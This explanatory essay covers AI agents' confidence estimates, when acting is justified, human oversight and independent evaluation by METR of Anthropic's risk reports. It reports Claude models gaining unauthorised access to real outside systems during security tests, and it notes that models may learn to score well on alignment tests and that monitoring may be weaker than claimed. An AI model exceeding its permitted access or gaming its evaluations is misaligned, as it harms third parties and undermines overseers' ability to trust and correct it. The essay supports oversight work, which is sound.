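An operator may not need a system's self-assessment if its failures follow a visible pattern. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog, and two fail in ways that are hard to relate to either. The owner of the first car can check a map and avoid mountain roads. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which a system is predictably correct and safe its valid operating range.

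### When a forecast justifies acting

A minimum score for the whole system doesn't settle whether a particular action is worth the risk. Suppose a success gains g, a failure loses L, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, acting gains on average

p × g − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × (g + L) is greater than L, so the rule is to act only if

p > L / (g + L)

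If a success gains 1 (g) and a failure loses 4 (L), the threshold is 0.8. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 85% passes, and expects to gain 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 per attempt. If it actually succeeds 35% of the time, the average result is 0.35 − 0.65 × 4 = −2.25. The rule is sound, but the agent's estimate of p was wrong. Large errors like this do occur: in a study by Kaddour and colleagues, a GPT model gave finished repairs an average 73% chance of success, when 35% had succeeded.

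An operator who keeps a log can replace the stated figure with a measured one. In this hypothetical log, the same agent made 200 attempts:

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 100 | 85 | +0.25 |
| 80% to 89% | 100 | 35 | −2.25 |

Every attempt passed the threshold by the agent's own estimates, but together they lost 200. If the operator had known the measured rates and allowed only the attempts in the first row, the agent would have gained 25. Using the measured rates helps this much only because the agent's confidence differs between the two groups.

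An operator needs less evidence to stop an agent than to let it proceed. If 7 of 20 logged attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 59%, well below an 80% threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 80%, the operator needs 14 successes in a row, or 21 out of 22. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 99%, and the operator needs about 300 successes in a row. Few operators will have that many comparable attempts at a task like replacing a production database.

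Other external checks change the stakes rather than the reliability estimate. A backup that cuts the loss on failure from 4 to 1 lowers the success probability needed to justify acting from 0.8 to 0.5, but an agent that succeeds 35% of the time still shouldn't act.

Human approval gives the agent a third choice. Suppose asking a person reduces the result by c, and that person blocks only the actions that would fail. Asking then gains p × g − c on average. Asking beats acting alone when p is below 1 − c/L, and beats doing nothing when p is above c/g. With c = 0.2 and the same stakes as before, the agent should act alone only above 95%, ask between 20% and 95%, and drop the action below 20%. The overconfident agent that states 85% would now have to ask, and it would gain 0.15 on average instead of losing 2.25. Real approvers make mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

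### How a robot's confidence changes what people do

These calculations assume that people follow the rule. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested what people do when a robot reports its confidence. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch at any time between steering the robot themselves and letting it drive. Debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself, and the task failed if it fell into a crater. Participants could see only the area around the robot and places it had already explored.

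Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group of participants saw reports based on 100 simulated runs of the task, while the other saw reports the computer picked at random. Everyone also did tasks with no report.

Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for each move they steered. Giving up therefore left them with two points. Compared with giving up, letting the robot finish gained them three points if it succeeded and lost them two if it failed. By the threshold rule, someone choosing only between those two options should have let the robot finish if its chance of success was above 2 / (3 + 2), or 40%.

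Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), but their other figures imply about 0.15. People also gave up more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks that nobody completed. The comparison doesn't show that the reports' accuracy caused the benefit, because any report might have made people more careful. Comparing simulation-based reports with random ones would have tested this, but the researchers left the random reports out of that analysis.

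Participants rated their trust in the robot slightly higher with accurate reports, but the increases could be due to chance (p = 0.06 for trust in its capability and 0.25 for trust in its reliability). How well the robot drove affected trust much more, by about one standard deviation.

Behaviour changed more clearly. Conlon and colleagues measured who was in control with

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

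which is 0.5 if the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10. People steered significantly more after reports of "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after better ones. They tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot with poor self-assessment could therefore lead people to take over when it was driving well and leave it alone when it was heading for a crater.

### Using confidence to direct oversight

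People can't check everything an agent does, so it makes sense to start with the actions it marks as doubtful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 75 fail, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 30 of the failures. An operator who checks those 100 finds about four times as many failures as the seven or eight expected in a random 100, even though the agent's self-assessment is imperfect. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear systems often switch to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a set limit.

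Checking only the actions that the agent is unsure about is dangerous because it misses failures among the rest. In this example, the other 45 failures are among the 900 actions that the agent was confident about, so nobody finds them. The operator's log would also lack outcomes for confident actions, which are needed to correct the agent's confidence. If an update raised the failure rate of confident actions from 5% to 35%, the log would look the same. A random sample of 50 confident actions would reveal the change, because it would contain about 17 failures instead of two or three.

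Operators therefore have good reason to add a check when an agent reports low confidence, but little reason to cancel one because it reports high confidence. If the agent's confidence alone decides when people check its work, a fault in its self-assessment also prevents the check that would have exposed it. Participants in the robot experiment tended to follow random reports even though they had a map. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues argue that keeping a person at the wheel of a self-driving car can make things worse if that person can't tell far enough ahead when conditions will become too difficult for the car.

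Good calibration doesn't remove the need for oversight either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a good score could become an excuse to deploy an agent too early.

### Evaluators from outside the company

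A developer that tests its own model has a similar problem to an agent that grades its own work, because it chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and benefits if the model passes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models, so it is not independent. Its section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" is not independent either, because Claude is one of the company's models.

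METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's Risk Report about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that were left out of the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no model could have established by assessing its own reliability.

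Jurkovic and colleagues' review was limited to the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact anything, and the conclusions stayed the same after it commented on a draft.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what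 they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's next reports, in November, covered how much AI is speeding up AI research and drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. An outsider can accept a developer's overall conclusion and still dispute whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

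Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence, so the public still has a second opinion from people who saw the data.

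Preparing for outside review can expose errors before the reviewers judge anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that relied on those instructions would have been wrong about what its actions affected.

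Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed a set of records containing the fourth case, an omission the company noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Claude was again reviewing Claude's work, but the scan looked for traces that don't depend on a model's account of what it did.

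Access alone doesn't give evaluators a reliable way to measure risk. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers rarely make claims about risk precise enough to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the model to do well on the tests themselves. An outsider can check the disk to confirm that a file was written, but nobody has yet defined an equivalent check for the claim that a model's catastrophic risk is low.
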